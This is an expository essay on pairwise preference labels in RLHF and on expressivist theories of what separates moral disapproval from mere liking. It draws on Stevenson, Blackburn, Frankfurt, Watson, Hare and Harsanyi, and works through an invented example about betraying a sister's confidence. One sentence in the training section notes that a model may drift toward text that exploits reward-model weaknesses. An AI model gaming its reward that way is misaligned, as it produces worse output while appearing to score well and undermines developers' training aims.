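# Moral Attitudes and Mere Likings in Pairwise Preference Data

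## Preference labels and the expressivist account of moral judgement

To produce pairwise preference data, a person reads two responses to the same prompt, usually written by a language model, and marks the one they judge better. Companies that build language models collect many of these marks, called preference labels, and train their models to produce more of what people marked as better, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

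A person can prefer one text to another for moral reasons or for non-moral ones, such as its length. Moral philosophers have studied a similar difference for decades. Expressivism, one of the main theories of moral judgement, holds that judging an act wrong is more like being against it than like believing something about it. Expressivists therefore have to explain how moral disapproval differs from mere dislike. Researchers can use such an explanation to look for the difference in preference data.

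### How comparisons train a model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, then fine-tune it on example responses that people have written. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains why developers go further. Good examples are expensive, and for qualities such as politeness or tone there is often no single correct response. People also find it much easier to compare two drafts than to write the ideal one.

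So developers turn to annotators, meaning anyone who supplies labels, whether a paid worker following guidelines or a user voting on a public site. Liu and colleagues illustrate the format with an item from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

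Many prompts have no right answer of that kind. In an invented example, a user's sister has told the user in confidence that she is pregnant, and the user asks for help telling their parents. Response A is a cheerful, well-formatted message, ready to send. Response B points out that the sister spoke in confidence and suggests talking to her first. An annotator marks B as better.

Nathan Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes several interfaces for collecting preferences. Annotators for Anthropic's early models answered on an eight-point scale with no neutral middle. Other interfaces offer five points with room for a tie, and an early version of the public voting site Arena also allowed ties. Developers commonly reduce each answer to a binary signal, with one response "chosen" and the other rejected, so little of this detail reaches the next stage. "Chosen"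 means only that the response was judged better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be correct or both wrong.

According to Lambert, professional workforces supply the labels for the most popular models. Companies also collect votes from ordinary users, sometimes for training and sometimes only to compare models. AI systems now supply some of the comparisons too, and the public does not know how much of this work people do for the latest models. Any finding about human annotators' attitudes therefore applies to an unknown share of the preference data behind current models.

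The next step turns labels into numbers. Developers fit a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score for the prompt it answers. They usually start from a language model that is already trained, remove its output layer, and put in its place a layer that returns a single number. To connect scores with choices they use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of the two responses. Then

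P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability that A is preferred is one half. If A's score is 1.1 higher than B's, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and 1/1.33 gives about 75%, or odds of three to one. A lead of 2.2 gives 90%, or nine to one. In the case of the sister's confidence, B might have the higher score. If B leads by 1.1, the formula gives A a 25% chance and B 75%.

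The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 3.1 and 2.0 predict exactly the same choices as scores of −5.0 and −6.1, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Liu and colleagues conclude that only reward differences are identifiable from pairwise data. A high score therefore places a response above others without showing that it is good.

The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For each label, a program computes the logarithm of the probability that the current scores assign to the recorded choice, then changes the parameters to raise the sum of these logarithms. If the current scores put A ahead of B by 1.1, the formula gives A about a 75% chance of being chosen. A label for A then widens the gap slightly, while a label for B narrows it three times as strongly. If a hundred annotators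 compared this one pair and 75 chose A, the two effects would balance at a difference of about 1.1.

With the reward model in place, developers train the language model against it. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left to run freely this process can go wrong, because the language model may drift towards text that exploits weaknesses in the reward model without being any better. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The quantity they maximise is

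average reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty and the divergence is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart. This objective has an exact solution, which practical algorithms only approximate: multiply the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/τ), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. With τ at 1, a lead of 1.1 triples the odds of the favoured response relative to its rival. With τ at 0.5 it multiplies them by nine. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model, but they train on the same comparisons.

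In the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things that a reward model compresses into a single score, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface. Honesty and harmlessness sound like moral matters and format does not, but the score does not represent moral and non-moral factors separately.

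### Moral judgements as attitudes

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism*, expressivists hold that moral sentences express non-cognitive mental states, which are like desires rather than beliefs, and that these states give the sentences their meaning. They therefore think that someone who calls lying wrong is expressing such a state, although the speaker seems to be describing lying.

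Expressivists and their predecessors use "express" in a special sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains by contrasting two responses to a play. A person who dislikes the play can say "I dislike this", which is a statement about herself and could be false. She can also boo, which voices her dislike without stating that anybody has it. On the simplest versions of their view, "lying is wrong" works in much the same way as booing.

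Philosophers usually explain the distinction between belief-like and desire-like states with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A shopper goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows, writing down everything the shopper puts in the basket. The two lists may end up identical, but they serve different purposes, as becomes clear when one of them doesn't match the basket. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that the detective corrects a mismatch by changing the list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. A belief is like the detective's list because it is meant to fit the world, whereas a desire is like the shopper's because it is meant to make the world fit it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

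Björnsson and McPherson, in *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*, use this image of the shopper to define the non-cognitive side of moral judgement. They call their position non-cognitivism, which concerns the state of mind itself, whereas expressivism adds a theory of what moral words mean. The difference doesn't matter for most purposes here. Even some people sympathetic to the view criticise the image. Núñez argues that expressivists should not give moral and other normative judgements the shopper's direction of fit, and suggests that such judgements might be feelings, or some other non-cognitive state, with no direction of fit.

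Expressivism is appealing partly because it doesn't require moral facts in addition to ordinary ones. It also helps explain why people who sincerely judge that they ought to do something usually feel some motivation to do it. On a view that goes back to David Hume, beliefs alone cannot motivate. If the judgement is itself a desire-like state, the motivation needs no further explanation. The reason that matters most for what follows concerns disagreement.

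Suppose that moral sentences reported the speaker's attitudes. If Jones said that lying is wrong, he would mean that he disapproves of it. If Smith denied that lying is wrong, he would mean that he does not disapprove of it. Both statements could be true together, so Jones and Smith would not be disagreeing. In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), Stevenson shows the absurdity of this by translating such a quarrel into reports of desire, where one person says that he desires something and the other replies that this isn't so, because he himself doesn't desire it.

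Stevenson's remedy was to distinguish two kinds of disagreement. People disagree in belief when one believes something the other disbelieves. They disagree in interest (later writers prefer "in attitude") when one favours a thing, the other is against it, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude as it is. In his example, two friends are planning an evening, one wants to go to the cinema and the other to the symphony, and each tries to persuade the other. Facts can help, such as that Garbo is in the film or that Toscanini is conducting the symphony, but they need not settle the matter, and Stevenson thought that in ethics they sometimes cannot. A sympathetic person and a cold one could agree on every consequence of paying a public dole to the unemployed and still disagree about whether it would be good.

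Annotators can be in the same position. Two of them might agree that the sister spoke in confidence, that the parents will learn of the pregnancy within weeks, and that the user means well, yet one prefers the cheerful message and the other objects to it. On an expressivist view, this is a clash of attitudes, and it can occur even if neither annotator is missing any facts about the case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that disagreement adds little independent support for expressivism, because the argument seems to depend on prior ideas, such as the thought that moral judgements guide action. Expressivists still explain moral disagreement as a clash of attitudes, and this explanation creates problems for them.

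### The moral attitude problem

Two friends who cannot agree on whether to go to the cinema or the symphony have clashing attitudes but no moral disagreement. Expressivists who treat moral disagreement as a clash of attitudes must therefore specify which attitudes have to clash.

Expressivists have to explain what distinguishes moral attitudes from other positive and negative attitudes. Björnsson and McPherson illustrate the difficulty with a sports fan who boos her own team for playing badly. She expresses a negative attitude towards the team, but she need not disagree with someone who thinks the players morally beyond reproach, since she can boo a bad performance without thinking that anyone did wrong. Judith Thomson made the same point about approval, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Someone might think that Alice ought to do a certain thing and also enjoy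 the sound of Alice's new violin. An expressivist presumably does not want to count these as the same attitude with different objects, so Thomson challenges expressivists to say what specifically moral approval is.

Alexander Miller named this the moral attitude problem, and it was present from the beginning. A. J. Ayer, one of the first philosophers to defend a view of this type, wrote in the 1930s and 1940s that "lying is wrong" expresses "a special sort of moral disapproval", which uses the word "moral" to explain what moral disapproval is. Stevenson did a little better. He wrote that when a person merely likes something, she is pleased if it prospers and disappointed if it does not. When she morally approves of it, she feels a rich security if it prospers, and is indignant or "shocked" if it does not. He called these examples rough and inaccurate, and he was right, since people can also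 be shocked by bad architecture without morally disapproving of it. Still, he usefully located the difference in how the person is disposed to react, rather than in what she says at the moment of judging, and most later proposals do the same.

An acceptable expressivist account of moral judgement must exclude aesthetic disapproval without excluding people who are plainly making moral judgements. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and followers of Kant, who do not, are supposed to disagree about which acts are wrong. As Björnsson and McPherson point out, an account fails if it implies that one side is not making judgements of wrongness at all. Merli (2008), in *Expressivism and the Limits of Moral Disagreement*, argues that expressivists cannot meet both requirements. They need a distinctive moral attitude to tell moral judgements from other assessments, but once they name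 one, a critic can describe people who seem to be having a real moral dispute without it.

Some expressivists have been tempted to reply that the narrowly moral question matters less than the practical question of what to do, all things considered. Björnsson and McPherson answer that this changes the subject. A person can decide against an act because it is expensive or tiring, without thinking it morally wrong. This distinction matters for preference labels because "which response is better?" sounds much more like an all-things-considered question than a moral one. An annotator can answer it sincerely and after careful thought without making a moral judgement.

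Cognitivists, who oppose expressivists and take moral judgements to be beliefs, face the same difficulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a person may believe both that lying is wrong and that Quentin Tarantino's films are bad, and that someone has to explain why only the first belief is moral. If the answer is that its content is a moral proposition, we still have to explain what makes the proposition moral. So rejecting expressivism does not remove the need to distinguish moral evaluation from other kinds. Expressivists have worked out several proposals about where in a person's psychology the difference might lie. Some look to attitudes about other people's attitudes, some to a readiness to judge every similar case alike, and some to the acceptance of norms for guilt and resentment.

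It may also be that no sharp definition exists. Simon Blackburn, a leading expressivist, has doubted whether one is worth seeking. Harold (2008) grants that moral and aesthetic attitudes sometimes blend, but follows Miller in holding that expressivists could still give a looser account of why the two so often seem different. The looser account would be enough for studying preference data, because researchers don't need to classify every borderline annotator. They only need to know what evidence makes it more likely that a person who marked one response as better disapproved of the other, rather than merely liking it less.

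### Four annotators and one label

Four annotators might all choose B in the comparison about the sister's confidence, but for different reasons. The first likes B's gentle tone and finds A's cheerfulness grating. The second thinks B is more useful, because a user who sends the message in A will probably make their sister furious. The third applies the guidelines, which rank responses that protect other people's private information above those that do not. The fourth disapproves of A because it helps someone betray a confidence, which she thinks is wrong.

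The annotator who likes the tone has roughly the same attitude to response B as Thomson's listener has to the violin. The one who finds the response useful combines a prediction about the sister with a wish for the user's evening to go well. The annotator who applies the guidelines produces something like the detective's list. She records which response fits the rules, and she may do so accurately only because she wants to do her job properly. She may agree with the rule or think it silly. As described, only the fourth annotator has the attitude that expressivists are trying to identify. Real annotators will often be in several of these states at once.

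The four rows in the dataset have the same prompt, the same chosen response and the same rejected one. When developers fit the reward model, each row adds the same term to the total, the logarithm of the probability that B beats A, and raises B's score relative to A's by the same amount. If these four rows were the only data, fitting would widen the gap between the scores without limit, but the many other comparisons that share the model's parameters constrain it. If a second annotator who likes the tone replaced the one who disapproves, and the rest of the data stayed the same, the fitted scores would be exactly the same. The data therefore don't distinguish disapproval from liking the tone.

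## Attitudes about attitudes

The annotator who disapproves of response A may also mind that other people are content with it, and she may be glad that she cares about confidences. These are higher-order attitudes, which are attitudes about one's own or someone else's attitudes. Liking a gentle tone is a first-order attitude, because its object is the tone. Several philosophers have used higher-order attitudes to explain what approving of something, or valuing it, adds to liking it.

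The idea has two versions. In the outward version, a person who morally approves of something also wants other people to approve of it, and objects if they don't. In the inward version, she wants to have the approval she has. A person can have either attitude without the other. A smoker may wish he had no craving without caring whether anyone else smokes. A football fan may want the whole town to support his club without ever having asked himself whether he wants to be a fan.

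### Wanting others to share an attitude

The best-known formula for the outward version is Stevenson's. In *Ethics and Language* (1944), he proposed that "this is good" means roughly "I approve of this; do so as well". In his 1937 paper, he used "I do like this; do so as well" to explain the non-moral use of "good", as in "this is a good book".

He thought the formula was inaccurate even for books. Nobody can like something just by trying, so ordering people to like it is no use, and a speaker has to lead them there by suggestion. His example is a mother who tells her children that "we all like to be neat". She says this to make it true, and wouldn't bother if she really believed it already. "It's a good thing to be neat" would have about the same effect, but more subtly, because it draws the children's attention to neatness rather than to their own likings.

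In the 1937 paper, people who use "good" try to influence each other's attitudes whether or not they are talking about morals. The moral use has stronger approval behind it, the kind that leaves a person indignant at a setback. Stevenson also says that people can very easily resist the non-moral kind of suggestion, which hints at a difference in pressure. But people can press a favourite novel on their friends much harder than they press their views about adultery.

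The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* collects some of his later examples, which support the same conclusion. In one, a museum curator wants to buy contemporary pictures, but some of his advisers prefer old masters. Each side wants the other to share its preference, but nobody need think that anyone has done wrong. Stevenson also allowed that people with opposed attitudes may leave each other alone because they are timid, lack time, or think the other person is too set in his ways. A woman who thinks eating meat is wrong may have stopped trying to persuade her brother years ago and still disapprove. The outward version is more plausible if it concerns what she would welcome or object to, whether or not she acts on it.

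A person's reasons for wanting agreement also matter. Stevenson imagines a munition maker who declares that war is a good thing and tries to persuade others. Suppose he does this only because war increases his sales. His wish that people approve of war is then like a restaurant owner's wish that people like spicy food, and is not evidence that he morally approves of war himself. A defender of the outward version should therefore count only people who want agreement for reasons other than personal gain.

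Blackburn used attitudes about attitudes for different purposes in two books. In *Spreading the Word* (1984), he treated a moral sensibility as a kind of function that takes a person's beliefs about a situation as input and gives attitudes as output. For example, one person disapproves whenever she believes someone has betrayed a confidence, while another disapproves only if he also believes the betrayal hurt somebody. People can approve or disapprove of such sensibilities, including their own. Suikkanen's *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism* lists these approvals among the attitudes that moral claims express on Blackburn's view.

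Blackburn needed attitudes about attitudes partly to explain sentences such as "if lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong". A person can accept this sentence without disapproving of lying. On Blackburn's account, someone who accepts it approves of sensibilities that join disapproval of lying to disapproval of getting one's brother to lie, and disapproves of sensibilities that include only disapproval of lying.

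Approval of sensibilities also helps expressivists explain moral error. If moral judgements are attitudes, it is unclear what people mean when they say that one of their own judgements might be mistaken. According to Suikkanen, expressivists can answer that these people are voicing the thought that someone whose moral attitudes they approve of might not share that judgement. Expressivists can also explain why cruelty doesn't seem to become acceptable when people come to like it. A person can disapprove now of cruelty in an imagined situation where she has learned to enjoy it.

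Ordinary likings are different, because someone who stops liking cheerful messages will normally think that her taste has changed and won't blame her earlier self for enjoying them. But people who take art seriously do talk about error. A listener may decide that for twenty years he missed what was good in Bruckner's music, and that a better listener would have heard it. Approval of sensibilities therefore distinguishes considered judgements from mere likings, but some considered judgements are aesthetic rather than moral.

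In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn asked more directly how an attitude becomes a moral one, and answered with an ascending series. It starts with simple preferences and dislikes, then moves up to stronger aversions such as anger, disgust or contempt, and then to reactions to other people's reactions. If you are angry about what somebody did, I may think it is none of your business, or I may share your anger. If I also want to encourage others to share it, I am treating the matter as a public concern, and it begins to look like a moral issue. A step higher, I am hostile to people who don't feel the anger, and higher still, to those who tolerate such people.

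In the case of the sister's confidence, one annotator may simply dislike response A. Another may be annoyed on the sister's behalf, and a third may also object to colleagues who see nothing wrong with the message. A fourth could object even to a supervisor who just says that people differ. Blackburn doesn't name a step at which morality begins, so on his account an attitude can be more or less moral.

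### Wanting to have the attitude one has

The idea of attitudes about one's own attitudes owes most to Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt defines a second-order desire as a desire to have or not to have some other desire. He imagines a physician who treats addicts and thinks he could help them better if he knew what their craving was like. The physician wants to desire the drug, but he doesn't want to take it and may make sure that he can't. When a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

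Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants to refrain, and wants the second desire to win. The wanton addict may have both desires too, but doesn't care which wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew the craving if it faded. According to Frankfurt, the unwilling addict can meaningfully say that the force making him take the drug is not his own, because he has sided against it.

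Frankfurt warns in a footnote that a second-order volition need not involve any moral stance. A person may form one capriciously, and it counts as an evaluation only in the sense that it is a preference.

David Lewis applied the idea to value in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989). He held, roughly, that values are the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. On his account, to value something is to desire to desire it. A thoughtful addict desires his high but wishes he didn't, so he does not value it. He may value a clear head, which he doesn't desire but would like to desire.

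Michael Smith points out in his contribution to the symposium that Lewis is analysing value in general, whereas Smith is concerned with rightness. Smith thinks that a theory of rightness would have to draw on a theory of value and on other things. One could therefore accept everything Lewis wrote about valuing and still need to know which things people value morally.

The economist Amartya Sen came to the idea of higher-order preferences by criticizing his own discipline. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) objected that economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to describe his interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual choices. He wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). One could make a similar objection to the single score that a reward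 model gives each response.

Sen's remedy was to let people rank their rankings. Suppose the user in the pregnancy example would rather send the message tonight than ask her sister first. She may act on that ranking and still wish she preferred to ask first, in which case her ranking of rankings puts the opposite one on top. If she had three options, there would be six possible strict rankings of them and 720 ways to rank those six. Her choices among the three options would show at most which of the six she acts on.

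Sen (1974), in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, used the prisoner's dilemma to show how a ranking of preference rankings could represent a morality. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if both stay silent than if both confess. They could both stay silent if each acted as though he preferred silence so long as the other was silent too. A morality can therefore rank this more cooperative set of preferences above the selfish one, and a still more considerate set above both. But Sen allowed that a political programme or the interests of a class could also supply the ranking of rankings, so a high place in it doesn't make a preference moral. Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, looked for versions of the economists' axiom of revealed preference that could accommodate Sen's criticism.

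### The opera-goer, the snob and the addict

A man who is bored by opera may wish he enjoyed it. On Lewis's account he values opera, which seems right, since he thinks it worth caring about. But his attitude is not a moral one. If he never acquires the taste, he may be sorry, but he won't think he has done anything wrong. The outward version handles this case better, because he doesn't mind whether other people like opera. If he only wants to enjoy opera to please his wife's parents, he resembles Frankfurt's physician, and a defender of Lewis would have to say that wanting a desire merely as a means is not valuing.

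A wine snob is a harder case. He thinks everyone ought to prefer dry wines to sweet ones, looks down on people who don't, and is impatient with hosts who indulge them. That puts him near the top of Blackburn's series. He is also proud of his palate and would hate to lose it, so he satisfies the inward version too. Yet he need not think that drinking sweet wine is morally wrong.

Some snobs have turned a matter of taste into something close to a moral issue, but many feel contempt for bad taste without the indignation that Stevenson associated with moral disapproval. To avoid counting their contempt as a moral attitude, one has to consider which emotions are involved as well as what they are about. Allan Gibbard does this by tying wrongness to norms for guilt and resentment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

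In *Which Passions Rule?*, Smith (2002) argues that Blackburn has not found any feature that makes certain desires and aversions especially suitable for moral claims to express. For all Blackburn has shown, they are much like an addict's desire for drugs. An addict might crave a drug and also crave company, so that he wants his friends to crave it too, is angry with those who stay sober, and is angry with anyone who puts up with them. He would then have every attitude in the series, yet in a calm moment he may still see nothing to be said for the drug or for his anger. The added attitudes seem to be further urges of the same kind as his craving.

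Smith thinks Blackburn could revise his account to make it more plausible. But he thinks Blackburn would then do just as well to give up non-cognitivism for a form of subjectivism, on which a moral judgement is a belief about attitudes.

Blackburn's best defence is probably to ask for more detail about this addict. If he disowns his anger when he is calm, he doesn't approve of the sensibility that produces it, and the account in *Spreading the Word* gives a reason not to treat the anger as a moral judgement. If he stands by it, defends it in argument and would be ashamed to lose his craving, he is more like a member of a sect that treats the drug as a sacrament than like an addict. An expressivist can accept that this man is making a moral judgement, and a bad one.

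This defence works only if standing by an attitude is more than having another urge in its favour. Smith can again question whether it is, as Watson did earlier in response to Frankfurt.

### Watson's objection

Frankfurt wanted second-order volitions to explain why some desires are more truly a person's own than others. Watson (1975) replies in *Free Agency* that these volitions "are themselves simply desires". If a craving conflicts with a wish to abstain, a further desire about the conflict only adds another competing desire. The person may not care which of his second-order desires wins, just as the wanton addict doesn't care which of his first-order desires wins. The same can happen at any higher order.

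Frankfurt foresaw the regress. He answered that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thinks this is arbitrary if it only means that the person refuses to go on. If the commitment does settle the matter, then in his view the commitment ends the regress, not the higher-order desires, and people can commit directly to a course of action without first forming desires about their desires.

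In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared the decision to stop with checking a sum. Someone who keeps getting the same result can stop without being arbitrary, because she has no reason to expect a different one. This is a good reply to the charge of arbitrariness. It also gives Watson some of what he wanted, because her confidence in the result entitles her to stop, and that confidence is not a higher-order desire.

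Watson also thinks that Frankfurt gets the order of events wrong. People deciding what to do usually ask which action is most worth taking, and give little thought to which of their desires should win. Once they have an answer, their reasons for the action are also reasons for wanting to be moved to do it. An annotator who objects to response A asks whether the message betrays the sister, not whether she would like to be a person who minds. If she wants to go on minding, this is because she already disapproves.

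If Watson is right, the inward attitude cannot be what makes her attitude disapproval, but it could still be a sign of disapproval. People who think betrayal is wrong usually don't want to stop caring about it, while people with a taste for gentle prose may not mind losing that taste.

Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and honest, define a good and defensible life. In his example, a losing squash player wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but sees nothing good in doing it. Similarly, someone raised to think divorce wicked may still feel guilty about leaving a marriage that she sees no reason to continue. Neither the desire nor the guilt shows what the person values. The account covers more than morality, since a good life may also include things such as opera.

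Watson adds that knowing what a person desires is not enough to tell whether the desire comes from their values. A wish to eat, for example, may come from hunger, concern for health or the pleasure of eating. He also doubts that the distinction is easy to draw in behavioural terms, because people are disposed to pursue both what they value and what they merely want. A preference label records a single piece of behaviour, so it is hard to detect the difference from a label.

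### What each annotator would have to think

The annotator who chose B for its tone would probably not mind that someone else chose A, since some people like exclamation marks. She may be content with her own taste or wish that cheerful messages irritated her less, but it doesn't much matter which.

The annotator who thinks B is more useful would want a colleague who chose A to reconsider. But he would first think that the colleague had misjudged how the sister will react, so they disagree about a fact. A researcher could learn more by asking him to suppose that the colleague agrees the sister will be furious and still prefers A. If he no longer wants the colleague to reconsider, he only wanted to correct a prediction. If he still objects, he has the kind of outward attitude Blackburn describes, and may have had two reasons for choosing B all along.

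The annotator who follows the guidelines thinks a colleague who marks A has made an error at work. She wants the colleague to record B but has no view about what the colleague should privately prefer. Her wish is about other people's labels, so it is not moral approval even on the outward version. She also need not want to care about privacy herself. If the company reversed the rule, she could mark A without regret.

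On the outward version, the annotator who disapproves of A would object to anyone who knew about the sister's confidence and was still happy with the message. She might object to a colleague who called it a matter of taste. On the inward version, she would also want to keep her disapproval, and would refuse an offer to cure her of it. She too could meet one of these conditions without the other. Perhaps she grew up in a family that treated every secret as sacred, and now thinks this was foolish. She still feels the old disapproval and marks B because of it, but wishes she didn't, much like the person in Watson's example who feels guilty about divorce.

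The label includes none of this. A researcher could collect it by asking annotators two more questions: whether they would mind if another annotator, who knew everything they know, chose A, and whether they would be glad to lose their own reaction to A. The answers would often distinguish an annotator who objects to the betrayal from one who prefers a gentler tone. But someone who prefers a gentler tone might also think that nobody should put up with chirpy messages, and be proud of her ear for prose. She would then answer yes to the first question and no to the second, as would the annotator who thinks the message betrays the sister.

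## Universalizability

An annotator can find response A grating today and enjoy a similar message tomorrow without contradicting herself. But if she judges that it would be wrong to send A, which gives away someone's secret, she seems committed to judging similar messages the same way, including one that gives away a secret of hers. The philosopher R. M. Hare based his account of moral judgement on this difference. He argued that someone who makes a moral judgement about one case must judge every relevantly similar case the same way, and he called this feature universalizability.

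### Hare's thesis

Hare thought that moral judgements are prescriptive as well as universalizable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he held that anyone who sincerely accepts that a person ought to do something has an overriding desire that the person do it. This puts him close to the expressivists, although he wrote more about prescriptions than about attitudes.

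Universalizability adds a consistency requirement. If someone judges that a person ought to do something in one situation, she must also judge that anyone ought to do it in any situation with the same universal properties, regardless of who occupies which role. Universal properties are those a speaker can describe without referring to particular individuals.

Hare also defined universalizability in terms of logic, as "being governed by a universal quantifier and not containing individual constants" (quoted in *Hare's Error*). A universal quantifier is a phrase such as "for every person", and an individual constant is a name. The principle "For all people x, y and z, if x has told y something in confidence, y ought not to tell z" meets this definition. A version that names Anna instead of x does not, unless the speaker can replace her name with a description of what makes her case special.

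Most philosophers agree that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stan does wrong when he lies to his teacher but not when he lies to his mother, so the two lies must also differ in something else, such as his reasons for telling them. Philosophers who believe in irreducible moral properties have to explain why those properties never vary on their own. Hare can explain this by consistency alone. People condemn an act because of its non-moral features, so a person who condemns one message and approves of another with exactly the same features is inconsistent.

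This explanation covers the judgements of a single person. Two annotators who disagree about the same pair of responses can both be perfectly consistent.

Universalizability also applies to judgements that have nothing to do with morality. If an annotator calls B better because it is shorter, she should also prefer the shorter response in any other pair that differs only in length. Wants are different, since someone who wants tea this morning can want coffee tomorrow in the same circumstances. Universalizability therefore separates judging from wanting, and an annotator who sincerely answers "which response is better?" is already judging. Hare's argument becomes distinctively moral when he asks people to apply their prescriptions to themselves.

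### Changing places with the sister

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare imagines that A owes money to B, and B owes money to C, in a country where creditors can have their debtors jailed. If B simply decides to jail A, there may be no argument against him. But if B says that he *ought* to jail A, he accepts a principle on which C ought to jail B too, and B is unlikely to want that.

The user who asked for help telling their parents about their sister's pregnancy can take the same test. If the user says "I ought to send this message", and not just "I'm going to send it", they have to state a principle that mentions nobody by name, perhaps that people who learn of a pregnancy in the family should tell the parents, even if they heard about it in confidence. The user then imagines a case with the same features but the roles exchanged, in which they are pregnant and have confided in their sister,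 who is about to send their parents a cheerful message. If the user can't accept the instruction "let my sister send it", they must give up the claim that they ought to send their own message, though they may still send it.

The user could try to avoid this by narrowing the principle, so that only elder siblings should pass on such news. Hare allows this because the new principle refers to no particular person, but the user must then imagine being the younger sibling. Replying that they have no secrets doesn't help, because the principle still implies what should happen if they did, just as B's principle applies to B even if he owes nobody anything.

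A user who loves being talked about raises a harder problem, because they might be delighted if the sister broke their news. Hare argues in *Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism* (1976), reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, that people who imagine themselves in another person's situation must also imagine having that person's desires. So the user has to imagine wanting the news kept quiet as much as the sister does.

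By then Hare also required people to consider every role and to give equal weight to equal interests. That includes the parents, who may badly want to know. If the sister were in danger and only the parents could help, the user might be able to prescribe telling them even while imagining being the sister.

### Generality, universality and impartiality

Generality and universality are different, though people often call a principle general when they mean that it is universal. Hare used "general" as the opposite of "specific", so generality is a matter of degree. "Never pass on a confidence" is more general than "never pass on a sister's news of her pregnancy unless her health is in danger". Both are universal, because neither refers to an individual. "Nobody may repeat anything I tell them" covers a great many acts, but it is not universal, because "I" refers to an individual.

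A universal principle can still favour the person who proposes it. Suppose an eldest child holds that eldest children may repeat whatever their younger siblings tell them. Her principle doesn't name anyone and applies the same way in all similar cases, but she may have adopted it because it suits her. To be impartial, she would also have to give her own interests no more weight than anyone else's.

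Hare tried to derive impartiality from the meanings of "ought" and "I". He claimed, for example, that a person who supposes that she is Napoleon thereby gives some weight to Napoleon's wish to win at Waterloo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this argument met with a lot of scepticism. One can reject the argument and still accept that similar cases require similar verdicts.

The economist John Harsanyi put impartiality into his definition of a moral preference. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, distinguished ethical preferences from subjective ones. He explained the distinction further in an essay of 1977, which *Utilitarianism and beyond* also reprints. Subjective preferences guide a person's everyday behaviour and usually give extra weight to herself, her family and her friends. Her ethical preferences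 are the ones she has in the possibly rare moments when she forces herself to be impartial. To find them, she chooses as though she had an equal chance of being each of the n people affected. If U₁ to Uₙ measure how well each of them would fare, she should prefer the option with the highest value of

(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

Suppose that, compared with waiting, sending the message is worth 1 to the user, who avoids an awkward conversation, 2 to each parent, and −9 to the sister. The average is (1 + 2 + 2 − 9)/4, or −1. The user would then have a subjective preference for sending the message and an ethical preference against it. In some experiments, researchers have put people in a similar position by asking them to choose without knowing which role they will have.

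Harsanyi's definition leaves out some attitudes that are plainly moral. A woman may think she must keep a secret for her sister because people owe special loyalty to their own sisters. Her principle is universal, since it applies to everyone, but it doesn't give everyone's interests equal weight. Impartiality is therefore better treated as evidence of a moral attitude than as a requirement for one.

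Annotators usually have no stake in the situations they read about, which removes the most obvious source of partiality, but their tastes can still bias their judgments. Harsanyi warns against using one's own dislike of seafood to estimate how much a devoted fish eater enjoys fish. An annotator who hates exclamation marks makes the same mistake if she marks down a message because she assumes its readers will hate them too.

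### Emojis, fanatics and particularists

An annotator might think that nobody should ever use emojis. She never uses them herself, and she would want people to stop her if she came to like them. Her view is universal and she applies it to herself, but it still looks like an unusually strict taste.

Hare could reply that the view is not moral unless it overrides her other desires, and that she would surely send a smiling face if nothing else would comfort a sick child. But we can imagine someone stubborn enough to refuse even then. He could also ask her to imagine being one of the many people who enjoy emojis. She might then see that a ban would be a bad moral principle, but we still wouldn't know whether she had held it as a moral principle or as a matter of taste. A universal prescription can be about almost anything, so universality is not enough to make an attitude moral.

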